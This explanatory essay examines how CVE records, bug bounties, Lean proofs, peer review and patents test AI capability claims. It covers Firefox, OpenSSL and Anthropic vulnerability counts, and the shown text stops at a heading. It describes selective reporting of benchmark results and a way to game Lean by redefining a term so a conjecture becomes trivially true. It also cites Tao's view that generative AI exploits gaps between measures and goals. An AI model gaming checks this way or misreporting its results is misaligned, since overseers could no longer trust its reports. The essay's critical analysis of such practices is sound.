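# CVE Records, Bug Bounties, Proof Checkers, Patents and Peer Review as Tests of AI Capability Claims

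## What outside records can show about an AI system

AI companies regularly announce that their systems can find security flaws in widely used software, prove open conjectures, write research papers or design new devices. These announcements are capability claims. A complete claim covers what the system can do, how reliably, at what cost and with how much human help, but most announcements leave some of that out.

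Institutions set up for other purposes already judge the kinds of work that AI systems are claimed to do. Software makers confirm or reject reports of flaws, journals send papers to referees, patent examiners decide what counts as an invention, and mathematicians can have a computer check a proof step by step. When an AI system's output goes through one of these checks, the result is a public judgment that the system's developer did not write. But that judgment covers only one flaw, paper or proof, and it usually lacks the information needed to test a claim about the system's capabilities.

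### Why a developer's own report needs a check

A developer that tests its own model chooses the test, the version of the model, the number of tries and the results it publishes. Those choices can mislead without anybody lying. One example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a handful of companies could try out several private variants of a model there and withdraw the scores they did not want. Meta tried 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. Suppose, to take the simplest case, that all 27 had been equally good and that their scores differed only by chance. The best of the 27 would still come out, on average, about two standard deviations above the true level, and a reader who saw only that score could not tell. (Real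 variants also differ in quality, so part of the best one's lead may be genuine.)

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critical study of AI evaluation. The same study concedes that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove. A more common problem is that outsiders cannot see enough to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. It addresses safety and security claims, and proposes auditors with access to confidential material, but the problem applies equally to capability claims. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual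 survey of the field, finds that the leading labs are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

### Registries and their verdicts

One word, registry, can stand for all the outside bodies mentioned so far. A registry is an outside institution or procedure that judges submitted work by its own rules and leaves a public result. An entry is one accepted item. Five kinds of registry matter most for claims about AI:

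- The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives software vulnerabilities public identifiers, and a CVE record means that a body with the right to assign one, a CVE Numbering Authority or CNA, has acknowledged the flaw.
- A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of security flaws, and a payment means that the software's owner found the flaw worth paying for.
- A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, tests every step of a mathematical proof by computer, and acceptance means that the proof is valid for the formal statement, the version of the claim in the checker's own language.
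- A journal or conference asks reviewers to read a manuscript, and acceptance means that they and the editors found the paper fit to publish there.
- A patent office examines an application, and a grant means that the examiner found the invention patentable, which roughly requires that it be new, useful and not obvious.

A registry is better evidence than a testimonial because it applies the same rules to every claimant, its mistakes harm someone, and it was not created to promote AI companies. For example, a firm that pays a bounty for a nonexistent flaw loses the money, and when a patent office grants a bad patent, competitors have to challenge it in court.

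Outside records vary in how impartial they are and in who is harmed by an error. A software maker is often the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products, and it has a reason to deny or play down their flaws. This bias works against a company claiming that its AI found a flaw, unless the same company also made the software. With a proof checker such as Lean, the people with a stake in its accuracy are the mathematicians who might build on a false theorem and the checker's developers, whose tool is of little use if it accepts one.

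### An early version: Koza's criteria

Researchers used patents and journals to judge machines well before the current AI companies existed. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, worked on genetic programming, a method that starts with a population of candidate computer programs, keeps those that do better at a task, and recombines and mutates them over many generations. The web page *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* (2003), which sets out Koza's standard, criticizes AI research for too often demonstrating its methods on contrived toy problems that interested no one outside the groups studying those methods.

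Koza listed eight criteria, any one of which would make an automatically produced result "human-competitive". Criterion A covered a result that had been patented, that improved on a patented invention, or that would qualify for a patent today. Criterion B covered a result at least as good as one that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted as new when it appeared, and criterion D a result "publishable in its own right as a new scientific result". Others referred to expert-run archives, long-standing problems and regulated competitions with human contestants. By Koza's account, all eight were independent of the AI field, so a result could not qualify merely because AI researchers found it interesting.

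By December 2003 the page listed 36 such results. Of these, 21 infringed an existing patent or duplicated what the patented invention did, and 2 were patentable new inventions. In the 21 cases, a patent office had judged a person's earlier invention, but no examiner had judged the version produced by genetic programming. The old patent showed that the problem had been hard enough for a human inventor to earn one, but that is weaker evidence than a new decision on the machine's version. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) reports, however, that most of these results were novel solutions that did not infringe. By 2010 Koza's count had reached 76, and the accompanying table listed a 2005 patent of which Koza was a co-inventor.

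The criteria are still used in the Humies, annual cash prizes for human-competitive results from evolutionary computation, which began in 2004. The organisers cut the eight criteria to four for the 2026 competition, and matching an old patent or paper no longer suffices. According to the Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027, a result may qualify if it would be patentable today as a new invention, or if a peer-reviewed journal has published it as a new result. Entrants must also describe their method in enough detail to make independent reproduction credible. The organisers also explain that "arms length" means the standard may not rest on the opinion of the author, the author's institution or close associates. One loophole remains, because saying that a result "would qualify" for a patent is still a prediction about what an examiner would decide.

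### What a verdict covers

An independent verdict can still answer a narrower question than the one the developer's claim raises. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that July's International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao gives a template for what a full claim has to contain: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality. People who fill in each "some" differently are making different claims, even when their headlines match.

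A claim about AI work that may end up in any of the five registries can usefully be split into six parts: the result is real, it is new, it is important, the AI produced it, the system could do it again, and it was affordable. The registries test the first few parts, but unevenly.

| Entry | Real? | New? | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | Usually: the CNA acknowledges the flaw | Partly: one flaw should get one record | No: severity scoring is a separate step |
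| Paid bounty | Yes: the owner normally checks before paying | Yes, for that programme: duplicates usually earn nothing | Partly: payment usually rises with severity |
| Checked proof | Yes, for the formal statement | No | No |
| Accepted paper | Partly: reviewers read the work and seldom repeat it | Yes, in the reviewers' judgment | Partly: standards depend on the venue |
| Granted patent | Partly: examiners work from a written description | Yes, against earlier public inventions | No: an invention nobody wants can qualify |

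Even a "yes" in the table can be thin. A checked proof of an open conjecture looks new by definition, since nobody had proved it before. But Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that a famous open problem may fall to a small tweak of existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can need time to separate a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. (Tom Adamczewski works at the research group Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős.)

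The table omits the other three parts because none of the five registries routinely tests them. Attribution, the record of who or what produced an entry, normally relies on what the submitter reports. A bounty programme pays the same for a flaw that a model found alone as for one that an expert found with a model's help. Some newer projects do request this information. According to the news page of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics, in August 2026. A submission file in Reservoir's *PalomarTemplate*, a template for preparing entries, has places for provenance, authorship, automation, the fidelity of the formal statement, and review. This is better than having no record, although the information still comes from the submitter.

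Outside records show even less about repeatability and cost. A registry entry records one success, but not how often the system failed beforehand or whether it could succeed again. Patent examiners don't ask how much the computing cost.

### From entries to ability

A developer, or a journalist, will often respond to the thinness of a single entry by counting many of them. A simple model shows what goes into such a count:

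*entries = attempts × success rate × share submitted × share recorded and credited*

The attempt count is the number of times somebody set the system to work on a target, and the success rate is the fraction of those attempts that yield a real result. People submit some of the successes and hold others back, perhaps because they look trivial or because nobody has had time to check them. The registry records some of the submissions, and only some of those records credit the AI system.

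One AI system, A, might succeed in 20% of 1,000 attempts, while another, B, succeeds in 0.4% of 50,000. Each then has 200 successes. If the people running each system submit half of these, and the registry records and credits every one, each system gets 100 entries. The count doesn't show that A is fifty times as reliable. At a hypothetical $10 per attempt, a success would cost $50 with A and $2,500 with B.

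A list of solved targets would not show how reliably a system solves them either. Suppose that system A has a 20% chance of solving a target on each try and system B has a 0.4% chance. A gets one try at each of 1,000 equally hard targets, and B gets fifty independent tries at each. A would solve about 200 targets. B's chance of solving a given target at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.004)^50, or about 18%, so B would solve about 180. An observer who saw only the solved targets would think the two systems were nearly equal.

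To recover the success rate, an outsider has to divide the number of entries by the other three factors. A registry that publishes how much it rejects can supply part of one factor, but whoever ran the system has the attempt count and the share submitted. The calculation also assumes that every entry is genuine and that the success rate is a property of the system, when the rate depends heavily on the choice of targets. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao told a reporter in April 2026 that current models are very good at going through big lists of problems to find the easy ones. A developer who picks such problems will get a high rate that would not hold up on other targets.

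One genuine entry in an outside record, with honest attribution, shows that the system did the task at least once, with whatever help it had. We can learn a lot from that single case if people thought no machine could do the task.

### Four ways a count goes wrong

Inflation is a rise in the number of entries without a matching rise in ability. It can come from splitting one finding into several entries, submitting trivial findings that a person would not have bothered with, looser registry rules, or more attempts. In the model above, a developer who doubles the attempts and changes nothing else doubles the entries.

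Gaming means satisfying a registry's rules while defeating their purpose. In Lean, a submission could redefine a term that the conjecture depends on, so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Adamczewski and Bloom block this trick by requiring every such definition to match a trusted copy. Tao expects AI to make gaming worse, and cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He argues that generative AI optimises for outputs that appear satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what people wanted to measure. He adds that the industry's financial incentives reward quotable achievements.

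Selection effects can make the overall picture wrong even when every entry is sound, because the entries the public sees differ systematically from the attempts behind them. Meta's 27 private variants are an example from outside the registries. Within the registries, a developer can pick the targets, submit the best findings, and then announce the most impressive of those accepted.

Capacity limits can damage a registry even when every submitter is honest. Most registries depend on scarce expert attention, and they developed when producing a plausible submission took real work. Tao describes a coming shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which AI-generated proofs pile up faster than people can verify them, write them up readably or referee them. An overloaded registry can let a backlog grow, check less carefully or turn submissions away. Each response changes the share of submissions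 that gets recorded, so the count changes for reasons unrelated to any AI system's ability.

### Tao's objections to announced successes

People have argued about the missing information most explicitly in mathematics, partly because a proof checker removes much of the doubt about whether a result is real. Tao said in the April interview that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In the Congress lecture he went further, arguing that most public evidence about AI and research mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom divide the complaint into four objections.

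The best-known objection to developers' announcements of mathematical results is reporting bias. Developers announce successes and not failures, so nobody outside knows how many problems the systems tried, and the announced solutions are, in Adamczewski and Bloom's phrase, "a numerator without a denominator". A second objection is that developers often don't report how many attempts or how much computing a solution took. A third is human scaffolding, the help people gave along the way. The users behind these results are likely to be mathematically sophisticated, and without the prompts an outsider cannot tell how far their insight steered the search. The fourth is contamination, since part or all of a solution may already have been in the published literature, and therefore in the model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, the lack of comparison across models. Different systems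 rarely face the same problems under the same conditions, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcements which system is better or when the ability first appeared.

These objections barely weaken a claim that an AI system has proved a particular theorem, if the proof checks, the formal statement is right and the attribution is honest, because earlier failures don't invalidate a correct proof. They are more serious for claims about rates, costs and independence, which are the claims that matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a system or trying to forecast what it will do next.

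One remedy is to keep using the registry to judge results, but to run the attempts openly. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 open conjectures in advance, gave each of five models $300 per conjecture and no human guidance, used Lean to check the proofs, and reported every outcome. The best model resolved 2 of the 68 in single attempts, and 5 when they added further, less systematic attempts. Choosing open problems avoided the most obvious form of contamination, because the literature held no complete solution to copy.

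First Proof, which Tao cites as an example, applies the same idea with human referees. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved without ever posting the solutions online. The organisers ran four AI systems on the problems, and thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, the referees accepted at least one solution as it stood or with minor revisions, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Referees could assess novelty and exposition, which Lean does not check, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that their judgments are subjective and that the whole process must be repeated for each new system.

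## How flaws found by AI in Firefox and OpenSSL became CVE records

When a company says its AI found a certain number of software flaws, the obvious check is to look for them in the CVE records. This check gave very different results in two cases from early 2026. The security company AISLE said its AI system had found all twelve flaws fixed in OpenSSL's release of 27 January, and OpenSSL credits AISLE staff with all twelve. Mozilla said Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's advisory, the public list of security fixes in a release, had only 41 entries, and three of them credited Claude. Most of that gap comes from how Mozilla assigns CVE identifiers.

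### From a report to a CVE record

The process usually starts with a private report to the software's maker, whose engineers triage it by checking whether the flaw is real, new, in scope and serious. A good report speeds up triage. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, Anthropic's reports included minimal test cases, so Mozilla's security team could quickly reproduce each problem.

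Next, a CNA has to decide whether to assign an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the software's maker, decide first. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and can direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure. An AI company therefore can't issue CVE records on its own for flaws in other people's software.

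The CNA needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, but nobody has to demonstrate an attack. If the CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should lean toward assigning a CVE ID. The published record must identify an affected product, describe the flaw and link to at least one public reference. The CNA may later reject the record, merge it with another, split it or mark it as disputed.

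The counting rules depend mainly on whether developers could fix one bug without fixing the other. If a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, happens only after a number has grown too large for its storage, the two bugs count as one vulnerability. Products that share faulty code also share one identifier, and a CNA that is unsure whether two bugs can be fixed independently should assign only one identifier.

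These rules are stricter in one direction than in the other. A CNA *must not* give two identifiers to fully interdependent flaws, but it only *should* give separate identifiers to separate flaws, and the CVE Program defines "should" as a recommendation. So the rules forbid counting one flaw twice, while a CNA that puts a hundred flaws under one identifier has only departed from advice. (The current version took effect in August 2026, after both releases, but its list of changes leaves these counting rules alone.)

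### What a record leaves open

A CVE record doesn't establish that anyone can turn the flaw into a working attack. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the Firefox bugs it had found in early 2026. The model was asked to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded with two bugs in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. Even those two exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

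Importance is a separate question too. The usual severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The CVE rules do not list a score among a record's minimum contents, so the score may come from the CNA or from a third party such as the US National Vulnerability Database. In CVSS version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the base score for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component is:

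*score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10*

*impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]*

*exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI*

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each takes the value 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If all three are 0, the score is 0. The other four factors are higher when an attacker can work over a network and needs no special conditions, no account and no help from a user. The easiest kind of attack has the values 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. If all three losses also have the highest value, the sum is 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

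BeyondMachines' *OpenSSL Patches 12 Vulnerabilities Including One Critical RCE* lists that score for CVE-2025-15467, the worst of the January flaws. OpenSSL rated the flaw High, one step below its top rating. The base formula doesn't account for how many people use the vulnerable feature or whether anybody has written an exploit. Labels also vary between scales. Action1's *CVE-2026-2776* gives a "critical" 10 to a Firefox flaw that Mozilla rated "high". Mozilla reserves "critical" for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using.

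Attribution is weaker still. CNAs are not allowed to credit anyone in a record's description, but they can name people, organisations or tools in an optional credits field or in their own advisories. The wording of these credits varies. Mozilla credits seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" for some Firefox bugs, without giving the model's version. For a bug fixed in Firefox 150.0.3, Mozilla (2026) credits "OpenAI Preparedness, Bill Demirkapi", which names a team and a person but no AI system. Someone who used a model without mentioning it would look like any other human finder, so a search of the credits can undercount AI's contribution as well as overstate its independence.

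### Firefox 150 and the missing 268

On 21 April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, announced in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. The advisory that Mozilla (2026) issued the same day had 41 entries. Three of them named Claude, which left 268 of the announced flaws without a visible credit. Mozilla later added two entries, both credited to its own fuzzing team, which feeds programs huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make them crash.

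*Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argued that the claim failed when checked against Mozilla's own advisory. If Mythos had produced 271 reports and only three had become CVE records, that was about 90 reports per record, compared with about five for Opus 4.6 in February. The post rejected the idea that the missing flaws were inside the advisory's three grouped memory-safety entries, because those entries named Mozilla engineers and the fuzzing team but nobody from Anthropic. It suggested that Mozilla might instead have counted raw submissions, defects that didn't merit a CVE record, or repeated instances of one pattern.

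Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026) explains that bugs found by Mozilla's own staff go into "rollup" CVE records, each of which can cover many bugs. Mozilla treated the Mythos results as internal findings because it had run Mythos on its own systems. The three rollups for Firefox 150 held 154, 55 and 107 bugs, 316 in total. That is 45 more than the 271 found with Mythos, because the rollups also include bugs that Mozilla found by fuzzing, by manual inspection and with other AI models.

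The three entries that name Claude are separate from the 271. Anthropic's researchers had reported those bugs a couple of months earlier, and Mozilla gave each its own record under its normal process for outside reports. So no entry in the advisory credits an AI for any of the 271, and the figure of three is not a count of what Mythos found.

This answers the blog's main argument, which relied on the mistaken assumption that the credit line on a grouped entry would identify the tool. The line named only the staff. Mozilla also reported that 180 of the 271 were rated high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, which doesn't fit the theory that they were raw submissions.

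The critics were right, though, that a reader who had only the April announcement and the advisory could not have confirmed the 271. The rollups cover enough bugs to include that many, but the advisory doesn't separate the bugs found with Mythos from the other internal findings, so the reader has to trust Mozilla for that split. Mozilla also ran the search, judged the results and assigned the records. It has little reason to exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in its own browser, although it had early access to Mythos through a partnership with Anthropic.

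Mozilla's monthly fix counts are evidence that doesn't depend on credit lines. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total consists of the 271, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 more internal findings. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos but went into other releases. Relabelling alone would be unlikely to produce such a large increase. The effort also took a lot of human work, with more than 100 people contributing code.

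The blog had also argued that the bugs credited to Claude were in code that fuzzers already covered, and that human researchers had found the sandbox escapes. Because of the general interest, Mozilla made public twelve bug reports that it would normally have kept private for several months. Several describe sandbox escapes found with AI. Another describes a bug that fuzzers had missed for years, in which a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a counter in the layout code. Mozilla chose the twelve reports and doesn't say which model found each bug, so they show that AI can find such bugs but not how often Mythos does.

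Attackers could not necessarily have used all 271 flaws. Schneier (2026) repeated the number in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, where "zero-day" just means a flaw that the maintainers didn't know about, though many readers will take the headline to mean ready-made attacks. Mozilla rates a bug as high based on its crash symptoms and generally doesn't build an exploit to test it. A single high-rated bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker would still have to get past the sandbox and the operating system's protections.

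### The 22 flaws from February

The Opus 4.6 scan is easier to check because Anthropic was an outside reporter. Mozilla (2026) published the Firefox 148 advisory on 24 February. Of its 51 entries, 22 credit people using Claude, the same number that Mozilla and Anthropic both announced.

Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 unique reports. About one in five (22) led to CVE records, and Mozilla describes the other 90 as bugs that were not security-sensitive. Anthropic checked its first few findings by hand, but Mozilla then encouraged it to send the rest in bulk without validating each one, which moved much of the triage to Mozilla. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that the organisation had mobilised "as sort of an incident response" to deal with more than 100 bugs.

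Mythos found 271 flaws and Opus 4.6 found 22, but this does not by itself show that Mythos is twelve times as good at finding them. The blog objected that the two numbers were counts of different things. This is true of the CVE records, because Mozilla gave each of the 22 flaws its own record but grouped the 271. The numbers may be fairly comparable as counts of bugs with a security rating. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 (64%) and 180 of the 271 (66%) as high, so there is no sign that it padded the later figure with minor bugs.

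The ratio still can't measure the difference between the models. Anthropic's team ran the first scan over two weeks, while Mozilla ran the second with its own pipeline, which split the work among many virtual machines and gave each job a target file. Mozilla attributes the improvement to both better models and better techniques for steering them, scaling them up and filtering their output. Separating these effects would require running both models through the same pipeline, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget.

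### Twelve out of twelve in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is an open-source cryptographic library that protects a large share of internet traffic. Its January release fixed twelve flaws. AISLE said that its "autonomous analyzer" found them all, and *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, OpenSSL's own list, names AISLE staff as the finders of all twelve.

| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 | OpenSSL, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
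| Flaws announced as AI finds | 22 | 271 | 12 |
| CVE entries at release | 51 | 41 | 12 |
| Entries crediting the AI's developer | 22 | 3, none from the 271 | 12 |
| Who ran the AI | Anthropic | Mozilla | AISLE |
| Maintainers' ratings of the AI finds | 14 high, 7 moderate, 1 low | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | 1 high, 1 moderate, 10 low |

According to the advisory from OpenSSL (2026), AISLE first reported one of the flaws, CVE-2025-11187, on 11 September 2025, and Hamza, a researcher from Metadust, reported it independently on 14 October. These dates support AISLE's claim to the original discovery. The second report shows that at least one other person was finding flaws in the same code at the time.

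The twelve OpenSSL records are stronger evidence than the Firefox 150 count. AISLE ran the search, but people outside the company decided whether each finding was a vulnerability, how serious it was and whom to credit. OpenSSL is also a hard target because researchers have examined it for decades, so an accepted flaw there is better evidence of capability than one in a little-used program. Anyone can look up the records and compare them with AISLE's claim.

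There is also some evidence that AISLE can repeat the result. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, by Fort, the company's chief scientist, credits AISLE with finding three of the four flaws in OpenSSL's September 2025 release, all twelve in January 2026 and five of the seven in April 2026.

The credits name people at AISLE and no AI system, so they don't confirm that AI found the flaws. That claim comes from AISLE, which says that all twelve were "discovered by AI and validated by our research team". People therefore did at least some of the work between the system's output and the reports to OpenSSL. AISLE staff also wrote or co-wrote five of the twelve fixes. OpenSSL's records don't show how long the validation took, how many false findings the team discarded first, or what the search cost.

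AISLE's share of the flaws in one release, twelve out of twelve, depends partly on how hard everybody else was looking. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's broader claim to 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025, which also depends on how hard others were looking. Neither share is a success rate per attempt or an estimate of how many of OpenSSL's remaining flaws the system could find.

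The search missed a flaw similar to one it had found. CVE-2025-15467 is a buffer overflow in the code that reads one type of encrypted message, and a malicious message could trigger it before OpenSSL checked who had sent it. In February, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that the code for a related message type had the same problem. OpenSSL added this to the existing record instead of creating a new one, so Lübbe's discovery did not increase the count.

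Elsewhere in the same release, one kind of mistake produced three records. OpenSSL's code failed to check the type of incoming data when verifying timestamps, when reading PKCS#12 files (which usually hold private keys) and when verifying signed messages in an older format. All three have the same finder and the same fixer, and OpenSSL rated them all Low. Separate records are reasonable because developers could fix each flaw independently. But if OpenSSL staff had found all twelve flaws internally and grouped them as Mozilla does, the flaws behind AISLE's perfect score might have shared a single record.

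### The Linux kernel's generous numbering

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became a CNA in February 2024. Their CVE team, by contrast, is deliberately over-cautious and assigns identifiers to a very wide range of bug fixes without waiting for anyone to demonstrate an attack. According to the kernel's documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because so much other software depends on the kernel, and the danger often isn't evident when a developer fixes the bug. This policy has produced thousands of kernel records a year and contributed to the general growth in CVE numbers.

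The policy is defensible because users would rather install an unnecessary fix than miss an important one. It also fits the programme's advice to assign an identifier when in doubt. Other CNAs are much stricter. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports the Erlang programming language, requires that attackers be able to exploit a flaw in a normal, supported configuration.

Suppose an AI system finds 100 separate memory bugs, none with a demonstrated attack. If they are in the Linux kernel, fixing them could produce close to 100 CVE records. If Mozilla's staff use the system to find them in Firefox, the bugs might share just three records. Under the Erlang foundation's criteria, any that work only in contrived setups would get no record. A company that wanted a large total could therefore choose software whose bugs get more records, without submitting any false reports.

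## Anthropic's vulnerability claims checked against public records

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many critical. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let them fix important software before attackers had similar tools. About a week later, a researcher searched the CVE records and found 40 that credited Anthropic's staff or collaborators, but he could link only one of them to Glasswing.

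Most of the missing flaws were still secret because the software's maintainers had not fixed them yet. By November, Anthropic had released enough figures for outsiders to test parts of the claim. Security firms hired by Anthropic had confirmed about 6,000 findings as real. Maintainers had fixed about 600, and they often rated the flaws as less serious than Claude had.

### The April search

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. The claim of thousands of serious flaws was partly an estimate. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. If that agreement held for the other findings,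 Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

An agreement rate on severity doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many times Mythos had flagged sound code as vulnerable, and compared the announcement to a highlight reel.

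Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, searched the full CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in third-party integrations. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them: 28 for Firefox, nine for the cryptography library wolfSSL, and one each for NGINX, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. Garrity could tie only one record to Glasswing, FreeBSD's CVE-2026-4747. Its credit line, "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", doesn't mention Glasswing, and the connection comes from Anthropic's own account.

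The count of 40 is a poor measure of what Mythos had found. It includes 22 Firefox records from the February scan, which used the older model Opus 4.6. It also misses flaws, because unpatched ones usually have no public record and CNAs fill in the credits field inconsistently. Fewer than 1% of the findings had been patched, so the database would have looked much the same in April whether Mythos had found thousands of real flaws or a few dozen.

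### Embargoes and hashes

Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret for 90 days after reporting it, so that attackers can't use it before users have a fix. If the maintainers produce a patch sooner, the researchers wait until about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic adopted the same periods for the flaws it reported in 2026.

Anthropic published fifteen hashes in April to show that it held findings it could not yet describe. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. If the function is good, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a different file that gives the same string. Anthropic could therefore publish the string immediately and the file after the embargo. Anyone could then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic had not altered the file.

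In May, Anthropic extended the method to a ledger, a public list with one hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Each hash is computed from a document that names the project and gives the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. Without that promise, a company could commit to thousands of guesses, reveal only the correct ones and remove the rest. A permanent ledger lets people count the entries that the company never reveals.

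A hash proves that a file existed, but not that the file describes a real flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files behind their hashes could be empty. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or posted the hash, so an outsider can rely only on the day someone outside the company first saw the hash. An early public record of the ledger's size is *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which told a public security mailing list on 23 May that the ledger had 1,611 entries.

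### From candidate to patch

The ledger is part of a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. The counts fall sharply from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What it means | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Claude reported a distinct crash or suspected flaw, and nobody had checked it | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | One of six outside security firms examined it | 1,900 | 6,376 |
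| Confirmed valid | The firm judged the flaw to be real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported | The maintainers received a report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | The maintainers responded | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | The maintainers fixed the flaw after the report | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic also calls the reported flaws "disclosed". As Coopersmith pointed out, this means only that the maintainers know about them, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the flaws are public. The 5,087 flaws reported by November were in 680 projects.

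In May, 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE record or a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice about a flaw that a project publishes on the code-hosting site GitHub. The November dashboard counts 733 identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories). That figure isn't comparable with the 88 because it covers every finding in the ledger, patched or not, and one finding can have several identifiers. For example, one finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP has two CVE records.

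Most of the reports counted in the table went to maintainers without outside review. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were manually validating every report before Anthropic sent it. By 22 May, according to The Decoder (2026), maintainers had received 467 findings that a firm had reviewed and 1,129 sent to them directly. Anthropic said that maintainers had asked for the unvetted reports. In November the direct reports numbered 3,225, or 63% of the total. According to the dashboard, these may contain false positives, and the 94.2% rate doesn't cover them.

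The number of candidates isn't an attempt count either, since it leaves out runs where Claude found nothing. Carlini and colleagues do give one attempt count, for the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic ran Mythos on it a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and found one serious flaw and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the serious flaw cost under $50, but they note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

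The November totals also include findings by other Claude models, going back to November 2025, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone.

The dashboard does not include Anthropic's largest claim. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. It gave a few examples, such as 2,000 bugs at the internet company Cloudflare, 400 of them high or critical, but did not list the flaws. The programme's original terms required partners to keep their findings within the programme, but Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had relaxed those terms.

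### How many of the findings are real

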